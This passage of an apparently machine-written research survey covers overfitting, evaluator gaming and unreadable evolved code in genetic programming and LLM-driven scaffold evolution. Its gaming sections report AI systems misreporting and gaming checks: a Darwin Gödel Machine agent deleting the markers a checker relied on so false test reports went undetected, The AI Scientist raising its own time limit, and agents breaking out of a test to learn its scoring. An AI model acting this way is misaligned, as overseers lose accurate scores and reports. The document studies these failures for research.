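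The rules in that scaffold were worded generally, telling the agent to save its best version before trying anything risky and to attempt a larger change when progress stalled. This advice isn't obviously specific to the three tasks, yet half of the gain didn't carry over to the most similar tasks. With so few tasks, some of the 0.12 was probably luck. The rest of the drop may mean that good advice for one kind of work is less useful for another, which would limit the improvement but wouldn't be a sign of overfitting.

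### How often researchers test on unseen tasks

By 2012, Dabhi and Chaudhary were recommending that GP users divide their data into three parts: one to evolve programs, one to detect overfitted programs, and one to estimate the error of the program finally chosen. Many studies of self-improving systems still don't do this. Chen and colleagues searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 90 that describe their own working system that way. In 60% of them, the researchers tested the result on tasks not used in any selection. Another 14 studies also used their test tasks to select something, such as the version to report. Five held out tasks for only part of the main result, eight didn't explain how their test tasks related to their development tasks, and nine tested only on the development tasks.

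The figure of 60% is probably too high, because the automatic coding seems to have given papers too much credit. A language model did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. A third reader then settled 177 disagreements between them and sided with the person in 174. Among the 22 self-described systems in the sample, only 45% had a clean test, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

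Held-out tasks can end up being used for selection without anyone noticing. In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds for agents that navigate and handle objects in a simulator. They split the tasks evenly into a search half and a held-out half, and the proposer never saw traces from the held-out half. With the larger of two executors, the success rate on held-out navigation tasks rose from 66.0% to 75.3%. But they tested the scaffolds from all ten rounds on the held-out half and reported the best score. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, even on held-out tasks. Some of the 9.3-point gain may be real, but the published figures don't show how much.

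A clean test of one winner is also weak evidence of what another run of the search would produce. In the deep-research study, three runs of the same search produced gains between 0.079 and 0.130. Only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each result beyond the development tasks, and the share in the hand-checked sample was 14%. These shares are low because full runs are expensive.

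When researchers published both development and held-out scores, the gap was often large. Chen and colleagues found 24 studies in which gains during development carried over only partly or not at all, although in six of them this was true of a baseline or variant, not the main method. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy on 60 coding tasks by 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, but the same scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two coding benchmarks that the search hadn't used.

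## Gaming the evaluator

A test on held-out tasks is only as good as the evaluator that scores it. Suppose a GP system is repairing a faulty sorting program, and the evaluator checks only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list passes on every input, including held-out ones, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

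This is evaluator gaming, because the evaluator did not check a condition its designers wanted, that the output contain the same numbers as the input. An overfitted program, by contrast, really does pass its test cases but fails on others. Fresh tasks therefore expose overfitting, but they do not expose gaming, because the evaluator gives the same false score on them.

Let E be the average score that the evaluator gives the winning candidate, and V the average that the designers would give if they could examine every attempt. With S for the search set and D for fresh tasks,

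$$E_S-V_D=(E_S-E_D)+(E_D-V_D).$$

The left side is how much the search score overstates the candidate's worth. The first bracket is the drop in score on fresh tasks, which comes from overfitting and luck. The second is the evaluator's error. Some evaluators score every candidate too high before the search starts, so gaming is only the part of this error that the search adds. For the empty list, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1.

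Measuring the second bracket requires a person to inspect the attempts, or another evaluator that doesn't share the gap. Zhang and colleagues ran a check of this kind in their main experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They tested the agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of the tasks, against 14.2% for the initial agent. A trick that exploited only SWE-bench Verified's scoring would not have doubled the Polyglot score. But both benchmarks grade code by running tests, so a trick that exploited a weakness common to such tests could still have carried over.

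### Where the line is hard to draw

Fresh tasks can miss overfitting too, as the LiveMath shortcut showed. The answers chosen there were correct, and the ALFWorld controller really did finish its chores, so in both cases the fault lay in the choice of tasks and not in the evaluator. A more reliable way to tell overfitting from gaming is to check whether the score for one attempt is true. If the score is false, the search has gamed the evaluator, but if it is true and the tasks are a poor sample of what people wanted, the problem is overfitting.

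By this test, some well-known examples of gaming are overfitting. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised their makers. In one experiment, researchers evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The roles changed in every generation, so the networks could not inherit the answer. Some of the best networks used little of their sensory input, because food and poison always alternated and a network could succeed by eating every other object.

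Each of those choices was correct, and the evaluator scored it correctly. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the objects, which changed the cases but not the scoring. Lehman and colleagues list this under badly specified fitness functions, but it has the same structure as the LiveMath shortcut.

Another of their cases began as overfitting and turned into gaming. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared, so the system did not delete them.

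That was overfitting to a fixed test. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as in the normal environment, but speeds kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and it still copied faster afterward. New inputs could not expose this because the test sampled a random behavior only once. This resembles the lucky scores in scaffold evolution, except that here selection had favored the randomness. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

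### Exploits from blind variation

GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs software, gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. When researchers ran it on a buggy sorting program, it returned a program that always output an empty list.

In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores because one program had deleted the files and the evaluator treated a missing file as a perfect match. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three projects, better scoring or a ban on certain behavior eventually led to properly repaired programs.

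Similar things happened well beyond software repair:

| What people wanted | What the evaluator scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature that walks | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| A creature that jumps | Greatest height of its center of gravity | Among others, tall towers that stood still |
| A creature that jumps, second attempt | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | A top-heavy pole that somersaulted, swinging its foot into the air |
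| Gentle braking for a landing aircraft | Mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Forces so large that the computer's number rolled over to zero |
| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Energy according to a physics model | All the atoms at a single point |

The two jumping experiments show that fixing one flaw in an evaluator can leave another. The same happened with the carbon atoms. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

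In several of these cases, the researchers became suspicious because the score was too good, and someone then watched the behavior or read the code. The somersaulting creatures appeared to jump almost ten times higher than earlier ones, and the aircraft brakes were nearly perfect almost from the start. An exploit that raised the score by a few percent would have attracted less attention, so collections like this probably miss the subtle ones.

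The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues can't show how often gaming happens, because they were chosen for being striking. The collection has 32 anecdotes from over 50 researchers, selected from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common surprise in the field, but they base this on informed judgment rather than a count.

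### A rule that took credit for discoveries

An early case comes from *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), which describes a program that searched for new concepts in mathematics, games and other fields by applying rules of thumb. The program stored each concept as a record with labeled slots, including one for the concept's worth and one for its creator. The rules were records too, so the program could modify itself by using rules to create and change other rules.

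According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, worth could rise no higher than 1,000. The creator slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but rule names gradually replaced it as the program made its own concepts.

Lenat recalled that one of the first rules the program wrote soon reached a worth of 999 because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The researchers were excited by the rule at first but could not see what made it so useful.

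This was gaming, since the trick would have worked on any future discovery in any field. It was possible because the rules could write to the same records that the program used to judge them. Changing which rule got credit was much easier than getting better at making discoveries. Lenat had also let the program edit its own control code, hoping that it would improve the code, but those edits always produced bugs.

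### A perfect score without a cure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit has the same structure. In very long conversations, the model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. It might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix.

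Each agent could earn up to two points on each of three tasks. It earned one point if its log contained no false reports, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. To detect false reports, the agent's code added special markers to the log each time a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating a tool call.

After 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 points and had made real progress. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls, and later versions used that record to remove invented calls from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so its false reports continued undetected.

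The trick did not depend on the three tasks, so testing on more tasks would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues identified it by looking at what the agent's code did. As in Eurisko, the evaluator relied on a record that the candidate could edit. The candidate could not edit the checking code, but that didn't help once the code's input had changed.

### An eviction policy that evicted nothing

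As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a short piece of text). For long prompts, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' results to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. They scored each policy by the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long prompts, after the policy had discarded most of the cache.

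Two of four 500-round runs produced policies that scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with no tokens discarded. Poudel and colleagues thought the scores were suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the policies kept and found that both policies kept all of them.

The cause was an edit that deleted five characters. The original code sorted the tokens so that the k most important came last, then took the last k. Without the second step, the function returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. With the step restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0 when they discarded 88% of the cache. The best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6, so the exploit had made a slightly worse policy and a much worse one look almost perfect.

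The false score of 95.6 came from the full benchmark, which is far larger than the samples used during the search. The first bracket of the formula was therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the error came from the second.

The exploit came back in a longer run and did more damage. At round 1,073, the search had a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. At round 1,264, a policy with the same missing step scored 95.6 and became the best in the run. Because it kept the entire cache, later legitimate policies had almost no chance of beating it, which also blocked further progress. Poudel and colleagues had to go back through the run to recover the legitimate policy.

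### Underreported memory

A smaller distortion is harder to spot. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write rules for a different kind of cache, which keeps frequently used data close at hand. Its evaluator was a simulator that replays recorded requests and counts how often the data is already in the cache. Each stored object needs some extra memory for bookkeeping, and the simulator uses whatever amount the rule declares.

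Several caching rules from a 50-round evolutionary search, including the best-scoring one, declared 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more objects than the cache had room for, which raised the hit rate. With a million objects in the cache, a rule could use up to 24 megabytes more than it declared. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the rules by hand, the best one beat a simple first-in, first-out rule by 1.2% to 13.7%, about as much as several rules designed by people.

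They describe the false declarations as bugs and violations of the simulator's requirements, not as gaming. Under the definition used here, the declarations count as gaming whatever their origin, because the false score would recur on any recording. Some other faults they found do not count, because nothing in the published account indicates that they raised the score. In a separate experiment, a coding agent wrote ten rules. Four of these changed counters that they should only have read, and one contained a memory error that the tests never triggered.

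Limiting what the model could edit prevented such faults but led to weaker eviction rules. When the model could only choose which of eight preselected objects to evict, it had no access to the simulator and could not misreport anything. The best rule of this kind was barely better than the standard method of evicting the object that has gone unused the longest.

### Evaluators that are themselves models

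In the cases so far, one extra line of code could have fixed the evaluator, but this is seldom possible when the evaluator is a neural network. *Rainbow Teaming*, described by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, used an evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that its developers could fix the weaknesses. A second model scored each response by estimating the probability that it was unsafe.

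The search found some prompts that worked, but it also found prompts so strange that the scoring model labeled safe responses as unsafe. As a result, the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares responses with each other instead of scoring each one separately, which proved harder to fool.

The scoring model made mistakes in a whole region of unusual text, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to end up in such regions. A person can correct individual mistakes but has no complete list of them.

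A model that reads explanations can also fail in a simpler way, by accepting false ones. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system meant to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One language model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely claimed a puzzle needed certain skills, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. This made the collection look varied when it mostly wasn't. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labeling model only the code.

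### Accident or design

Genetic programming finds exploits only by accident, whereas an LLM that proposes changes could write one on purpose if it reads the scoring code. But the LLM also makes mistakes, and selection can favor one that happens to raise the score, just as it favors a lucky mutation.

The missing step in the eviction policies looks like an accident. Leaving out a few characters is a common programming mistake, and the proposer was a fairly small model whose prompt contained earlier policies but not the evaluator. During the longer run, the model also didn't reason step by step. A comment in the file marked the function as off limits, but the prompt template didn't mention the restriction, and OpenEvolve didn't enforce it.

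Slips like this need not be common. If one edit in 500 drops the step, the chance that it happens at least once in a run of 500 edits is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500}\approx 0.63,$$

and in a run of 1,500 edits it is 95%. Selection does the rest, because the slip outscores every honest policy.

An incident with The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research with language models, looks more deliberate. Dharna and colleagues report that when an experiment exceeded the two-hour time limit in its code, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The edit addressed the obstacle so directly that it is unlikely to have been an accident. The obstacle was a time limit, not a score, but an agent that can respond to an error message this way could do the same with a scoring rule.

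The Darwin Gödel Machine's case is harder to classify. The agent couldn't see the checking code, and a comment in its edit gives an innocent purpose: "Use structured format instead of text markers." A programmer tidying up the logs might have made the same change. But the agent had been instructed not to touch the markers, so it could tell that they mattered. It reached a perfect score in two modifications, which fits either explanation.

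Zhang and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the checking code. Accidental slips should be about equally common either way, so a difference would indicate that the agent used what it read. But a visible checker might also lead an agent to edit the logging code more often for innocent reasons.

A better test would sample edits before selection acts on them. Researchers could send a proposer the same prompt 200 times with the checking code and 200 times without it, and count the exploits. Four exploits in each group would point to accidents, but 40 with the code and four without it would be very hard to explain by chance. The proposer's written reasoning can also help if it mentions the gap, though a missing mention proves little because Dharna and colleagues leave open whether such reasoning can be trusted.

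There is some evidence from outside scaffold evolution that agents look for this information. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that a large group of agents had broken out of a security test mainly to learn how it was scored.

### Whether capable models make it worse

*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Dharna and colleagues argue that large models do not fix these failures and can "supercharge" them. They argue that the common sense a model learns from human writing makes a search better at finding exploits, even though it also gives the model some idea of what people want.

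Their best evidence comes from an agent trained to play NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers trained it with rewards based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress, and it succeeded in 40% of games, far more than they expected. But it had never left the first level. It looked for a yellow mold and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters' appearances keep changing. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the evaluator recorded a success.

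Every game had a new dungeon, so this is also a clear case of a false score that persists on fresh tasks. Earlier methods had not found the exploit in the same environment. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more thoroughly and reach rarer parts of the game.

Experience with FunSearch, Google DeepMind's system for evolving mathematical programs with a language model, suggests that using such a model changes the exploits less than one might expect. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that evolved programs had altered their own input, returned the wrong type of number to confuse the scoring, and found the correct answer in memory and changed it. The last of these closely resembles the deletion of the answer files in GenProg, which did not use a language model.

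One anecdote in the collection, however, suggests that greater skill can reduce gaming when the honest route eventually earns more reward. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, starting from a model that had learned from videos of human players. A glitch let a player make a table appear in the inventory without crafting it. The table was useless, but the agent still received the reward. An agent that started from the general model exploited the glitch. One that started from a model trained on the opening minutes of human games did not, perhaps because it already knew how to craft a real table, which it could then use to earn larger rewards.

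Poudel and colleagues also recommend stronger proposers with step-by-step reasoning, which they expect to follow restrictions that the software doesn't enforce. They base this advice on the failures they encountered and didn't run a comparison to test it.

The two views can both be true. A strong proposer probably makes fewer mistakes and follows more instructions, but it can also find gaps in the evaluator that a weak one would miss. The anecdotes can't show which effect is larger, because researchers selected them for being surprising and nobody recorded how many edits didn't exploit the evaluator. There is stronger evidence that a more thorough search finds more exploits, whatever the model, as with the rare scheduling exploit described earlier.

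### Whether inheritance spreads an exploit

A program's descendants should inherit any exploit in its code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses something important, self-improvement could amplify the problem over generations. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument at greater length, and expect selection to favor harmful changes that raise the score and inheritance to pass them on.

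The reasoning holds for a simple GP system. Suppose one program in a population of 600 has an exploit that beats every honest score. Each parent is the better of two programs drawn at random, and children are exact copies. If q is the share of programs with the exploit, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − q)². The share roughly doubles each generation at first, passes one half in the ninth and reaches 99.9% in the twelfth.

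Real edits don't make exact copies, so a later edit could remove the exploit by chance. But a search would discard the repaired child because it would score lower. Restoring the missing step in the better of the two eviction policies lowered its score from 95.6 to 68.2.

An archive slows the spread of an exploit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an exploit passes only to the descendants of the agent that has it. If the chance of becoming a parent were exactly proportional to score, the system would pick the agent with the false 2.0 only 20% more often than the one with a genuine 1.67. The system also prefers agents with few children, which would reduce this advantage as the agent with the false score had more of them.

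The measurements support only parts of this argument. Zhang and colleagues document the exploit in one agent and do not report how many of its descendants kept it. In the eviction search, a policy with the exploit replaced one without it as the best in the run, but the two policies came from different lines of descent. This is evidence that selection favored an exploit, but it does not show how far the exploit was inherited.

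Lin and colleagues measure persistence in Hermes, an agent framework that updates its own memory and tools. They planted 40 attacks, and all 40 persisted, while the framework's security scanner blocked only one. This shows that harmful content can survive in an agent that saves its own changes. But the researchers wrote the attacks, which did not have to compete for the highest score, so the result doesn't measure how evaluator exploits spread.

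Exploits can also spread without inheritance. When the GenProg program deleted the answer files, every other program in the population, related or not, also got a perfect score. Removing that program and its descendants would not have corrected the other scores until someone restored the files.

In scaffold evolution, a proposer with access to every earlier candidate, as in Meta-Harness, could also copy a high-scoring exploit from one branch to another. Tracing the exploit through the family tree would then miss some of the scaffolds that have it.

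## Evolved solutions that people cannot read

Researchers caught several of the exploits described above by reading the evolved code, but this method works only if a person can understand the code. People who call a program unreadable may mean that its text is hard to follow, that nobody knows why it works, or that nobody can tell which of its parts matter. These are separate problems, and clear names and comments mainly help with the first.

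### What makes an evolved program unreadable

Evolved formulas are often hard to follow because they are a long way of writing something short. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, give examples of redundant pieces, and this formula combines two of them:

$$\big(x_0+0\times(3\times x_1)\big)+(x_1+x_1+x_1)-(3\times x_1)+x_3$$

The expression has 19 nodes when stored as a tree. The multiplication by zero reduces the first bracket to x₀. The sum x₁ + x₁ + x₁ equals 3 × x₁, so the next two terms cancel. That leaves x₀ + x₃, which has three nodes.

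It is also hard to see which parts of the long version matter. The variable x₁ appears five times but doesn't affect the result, while x₃ appears only once and does. A little algebra is enough to show this here, but an evolved tree can have hundreds of nodes.

A short formula can still be hard to understand. One dataset in Banzhaf and Bakurov's study describes 358 drugs by 241 features each, and the task is to predict how much of a dose reaches the bloodstream. Suppose GP found that feature 17 divided by feature 203 predicts this well. A chemist could easily do the division but might not know why it works or whether it would work for a new kind of drug.

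### How much of an evolved tree affects its output

Banzhaf and Bakurov borrow two terms from biology. The genotype is the whole tree that crossover and mutation act on, and the phenotype is the part that determines the program's behavior. They extract the phenotype automatically:

1. Run the program on the training data and record the output of every subtree.
2. Find subtrees whose outputs match in every training case.
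3. Take the largest subtree that has a match and put the smallest matching subtree in its place.
4. Repeat until no matches are left.

They applied this to five prediction problems, with 30 runs of 100 generations and no limit on tree size. On average, the phenotypes were a third to half the size of the trees, so removing half to two-thirds of a typical tree would not change its predictions on the training data.

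A looser version of the procedure also merges subtrees whose outputs are nearly the same. For example, if x₃ is always tiny, x₀ + x₃ becomes x₀. These merges made the programs 10 to 20 times smaller, but ruined the best ones. With the roughest approximations, the best program of each generation hardly improved over the whole run. One program for predicting a property of concrete shrank to a single node. The best programs evidently depended on many small corrections, which a reader looking for the main idea would want to skip.

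Even the exact version can mislead a reader, because it compares outputs only on the training data. In the overfitted formula from earlier, x² + x + 1 + sin(10πx), the sine term is zero in all 21 fitness cases, so the procedure would delete it. A reader would then see the correct formula, even though the evolved program would still be wrong between the cases.

### A circuit that needed its unconnected parts

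The best-known case in which people could not tell which parts of an evolved solution mattered comes from hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip using a genetic algorithm, a relative of GP that breeds strings of bits instead of program trees. The bits set the connections and functions of 100 cells on the chip. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than one cycle of the tones.

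After 5,000 generations, the circuit appeared to do this perfectly. Thompson first ruled out the cells and wires with no path to the output, which left only about half of them. A program then repeatedly picked a cell at random and fixed its output at a constant value, restoring the cell only if the score fell. In the end, the circuit needed only 32 working cells.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output, so they looked unnecessary on the wiring diagram. Fixing the value of one such cell severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

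The search for removable cells could miss some that mattered, because fixing just one of them lowered the score too little to detect. Fixing all of them together did noticeable damage. Thompson had to check these cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

Scaffolds have hidden connections too, because any part of a prompt can affect how the model responds to the rest. Even removing the description of a tool that the agent never uses could change what the agent does.

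### Explanations that come with the code

Language models usually write code that is easy to follow, often with an explanation in a docstring at the start of a function. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair each member of one set with exactly one member of another. In these problems the explanation matters as much as the score, because a program can always pair up two lists of equal length, but mathematicians want a rule that reveals how the two sets are related.

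OpenEvolve solved one of three problems, rediscovering a known bijection after 60 iterations. The inputs are sequences of up and down steps that end at their starting height and return to it only after a multiple of four steps. The outputs are sequences of the same length that end at their starting height and never go below it. The program works like this:

1. Cut the input where it first returns to its starting height.
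2. Remove the first and last steps of the first piece. If the piece was below the starting height, swap its ups and downs. Call the result X.
3. Convert the rest of the input in the same way, and call the result R.
4. If the first piece was above the starting height, output up, X, down, R. If it was below, output up, R, down, X.

To show that the rule is reversible, we need to tell which part of the output is X, and we can do this by length. R always has a length divisible by four, but X never does because it is two steps shorter than the first piece, whose length is divisible by four.

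The program's docstring is more than 600 words long and includes the condition about multiples of four, but only as part of a needlessly complicated test. The docstring is still a good start on explaining why the program works. Brown and colleagues think such text could help a mathematician write a proof if someone checks it carefully.

The researchers had less success in a side project, where they gave OpenEvolve a formula and asked for a family of objects that the formula counts. The programs often had long docstrings with elaborate, promising definitions, but these turned out to be incomplete or meaningless when the researchers tried to construct an example. A computer could check that the counts were right, but a person had to find the problem with the definitions. In one of the main problems, the model also gave the name of a famous bijection to the wrong map.

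Having a second model check the explanations did not solve this. In the bijection problems, a model judged, among other things, whether the code matched its docstring. When the same model judged the same program repeatedly, it gave scores across the whole possible range.

Differences in the text can also be misleading. The 73 programs from the successful search computed only 26 different mappings, and some that computed the same mapping looked very different. A reviewer comparing versions could spend a lot of time on changes that had no effect.

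### Three experts with the same instructions

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) argue in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, an early study of scaffold evolution, that searching over code makes agents easier to interpret because people can often read the code. In their method, GPT-4o writes new agents in Python, and those agents use GPT-3.5 to do the tasks. One test used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the agent must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

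The best agent for ARC wrote five candidate solutions, asked for "human-like" feedback, consulted an Efficiency Expert, a Readability Expert and a Simplicity Expert, and then revised each solution three times. The structure is easy to follow, but it is unclear why these experts would raise the score, since ARC gives no credit for efficient or readable code.

The published code makes the advisors' contribution even more doubtful. The function that creates an advisor takes a name and then a role, but the evolved code passes each expert title as the name. All three advisors therefore keep the default role of "helpful assistant" and get the same instruction and inputs. The code then stores their comments by role, so each set overwrites the one before and only the last remains.

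A later line, commented "Avoid redundancy", splits all the feedback into single words, drops the repeats and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The model that revises the solution gets the result under the label "Structured Feedback".

The listing may differ from the code that ran, because Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for publication and one line near the end would crash as printed. If the listing is accurate in these places, the committee beat the hand-designed agents even though its three experts were identical and its feedback was scrambled. The gain may have come from repetition, since the agent makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle and tests its solutions on the example grids along the way.

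Descriptive names can make it harder to see which parts of a scaffold matter. A reader would naturally assume that a component named "Readability Expert" checks for readability, even if it doesn't, but would have no reason to assume this of a random subtree in genetic programming.

### Removing parts to see what they do

A direct way to find out whether a part matters is to remove it and measure the change, which is called ablation. This is the only check possible for prompts. With GP formulas, anyone can also calculate what a given node does because, as Banzhaf and Bakurov point out, the formulas relate inputs to predictions explicitly.

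Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, ran an ablation on a human-designed team in which a Planner breaks a problem down, an Executor solves it, and a Reviewer decides whether to submit the answer. They call a part load-bearing if removing or changing it reliably lowers performance when the number of model calls and the available information stay the same. They replaced the three role descriptions with one generic prompt and tested both versions of the team on competition mathematics and science problems.

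Removing the roles did not lower the accuracy of the first submitted answer. After a wrong first answer, the team without roles recovered more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark. The Reviewer often withheld approval, so the team with roles submitted fewer answers and got less feedback from an evaluator that knew the solution.

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced the team to submit an answer in every cycle. On 400 problems with one model, the share of failures that ended in a correct answer rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The Reviewer's main effect was to cut the team off from useful feedback, which its name does not suggest. Removing the roles had shown only that they mattered after a failure, and the second experiment was needed to explain why. Both results are exploratory, and few real tasks come with an evaluator that knows the answer.

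Roles do matter in some systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports an experiment with AgentDropout, a method that learns how to arrange a team of agents. Swapping in roles learned for a different subject usually hurt more than swapping in connections learned for a different subject. This is a different test from deleting the roles, though, because an unsuitable role can do harm that a missing role would not.

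Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents that Matter* that which agents look important depends on the test. In teams with a coordinator, the various methods of removing agents concentrated importance on a few of them, because the rest of the team can't work without a coordinator. Changing the language model of one agent at a time spread importance much more evenly.

### When parts interact

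Ablation is harder to interpret when parts depend on each other. Suppose a scaffold solves 60% of its tasks with parts A and B and 50% with neither. If the parts are two checks that catch the same mistakes, removing only one leaves the score at 60%. If A saves notes that B reads, and neither is useful alone, removing either one drops the score to 50%.

| Version | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
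|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 60% | 50% |
| B only | 60% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from removing one part | 0 points | 10 points |
| Shapley value of each part | 5 points | 5 points |

Removing one part at a time makes both checks look useless, although removing both would lower the score by 10 points. With the notes, removing either part lowers the score by the full 10 points, so the parts' measured contributions add up to twice the real gain.

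The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the n parts could be added:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[S(\text{parts before } i,\text{ plus } i)-S(\text{parts before } i)\big]$$

Here S is the score of a scaffold with only those parts. The values add up to the real gain, but they are the same in both columns, so only the four separate scores show whether A and B are substitutes or partners. With ten parts, there would be 1,024 versions to test.

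In Lu and colleagues' experiments, removing one agent at a time identified the key agents about as well as methods that test many combinations of agents, and used between a twelfth and a half of the resources. Their teams had at most six agents, each with its own specialty. An evolved prompt that repeats a rule in three places is more likely to contain backups that this method would miss.

Lu and colleagues found that language models are unreliable at judging which parts matter, though asking them would take far less compute than real runs. They had models predict what would happen without certain agents and compared the predictions with real runs. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of the errors, the model predicted success but the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5 mini.

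Noise also limits ablation. Suppose a scaffold solves 60% of its tasks and one paragraph of its prompt contributes two percentage points. If attempts were independent, the difference would equal twice its standard deviation only after about 4,800 attempts with the paragraph and 4,800 without it. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but small effects still take many attempts to measure.

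These problems also affect automatic simplification, which deletes one part after another and keeps each deletion that doesn't lower the score. As with Thompson's circuit, losses too small to detect individually can add up. If two checks catch the same mistakes, the order of deletion decides which one survives and looks essential. Simplification can also delete code for rare events, since a routine that handles lost network connections looks useless if no connection fails during the tests. A simplified copy still helps people understand a scaffold, as long as they don't assume that it behaves like the original in every situation.

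### Finding the code behind a behavior

Even well-written code is hard to follow when one behavior depends on many files. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guide arranged by what a scaffold does. Ordinary program analysis first extracts the functions or files and the calls between them. A language model then sorts the functions or files into stages of the agent's work and describes them at three levels of detail, with links to the code. After every edit, the system updates the affected entries and sets aside any entry it can't match to the current code. This should prevent some of the outdated descriptions that accumulate in ordinary comments.

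They tested the guide on two open-source scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Terminus-2, with 30 requested changes for each. A language model planned every change with and without the guide, and three models judged the plans. On Codex, the plan made with the guide won 38.3% of the comparisons and lost 28.3%. On Terminus-2, it won 45.6% and lost 26.7%. The rest were ties. With the guide, the planner also used 12.7% fewer tokens on Codex and 8.6% fewer on Terminus-2.

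How much the guide helped the planner find the right place depends on which reference plan is used for comparison. On Codex, the share of plans that missed every file in Claude Opus 4.8's plan fell from 37.0% to 14.8%. Measured against GPT-5.5's plan, the share stayed at 21.4%. One of the three judges was the model that wrote the plans. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the guide would help a human reviewer. It also covers only where a behavior is in the code. A guide to the ARC committee could help a reader find the Readability Expert without showing whether that expert does anything.

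### The case for readable edits

Scaffold evolution still leaves a much more informative record than GP did. A GP system can log every crossover, but each entry shows only that a piece of one tree moved to another. A proposer's edit is a change to ordinary code, often with a stated reason. Hu and colleagues could trace the ideas behind their committee through the search, from varied feedback in iteration 5 to experts for particular qualities in iteration 11 and human-like feedback in iteration 12. This history explains where the design came from, even if the finished code did not implement it.

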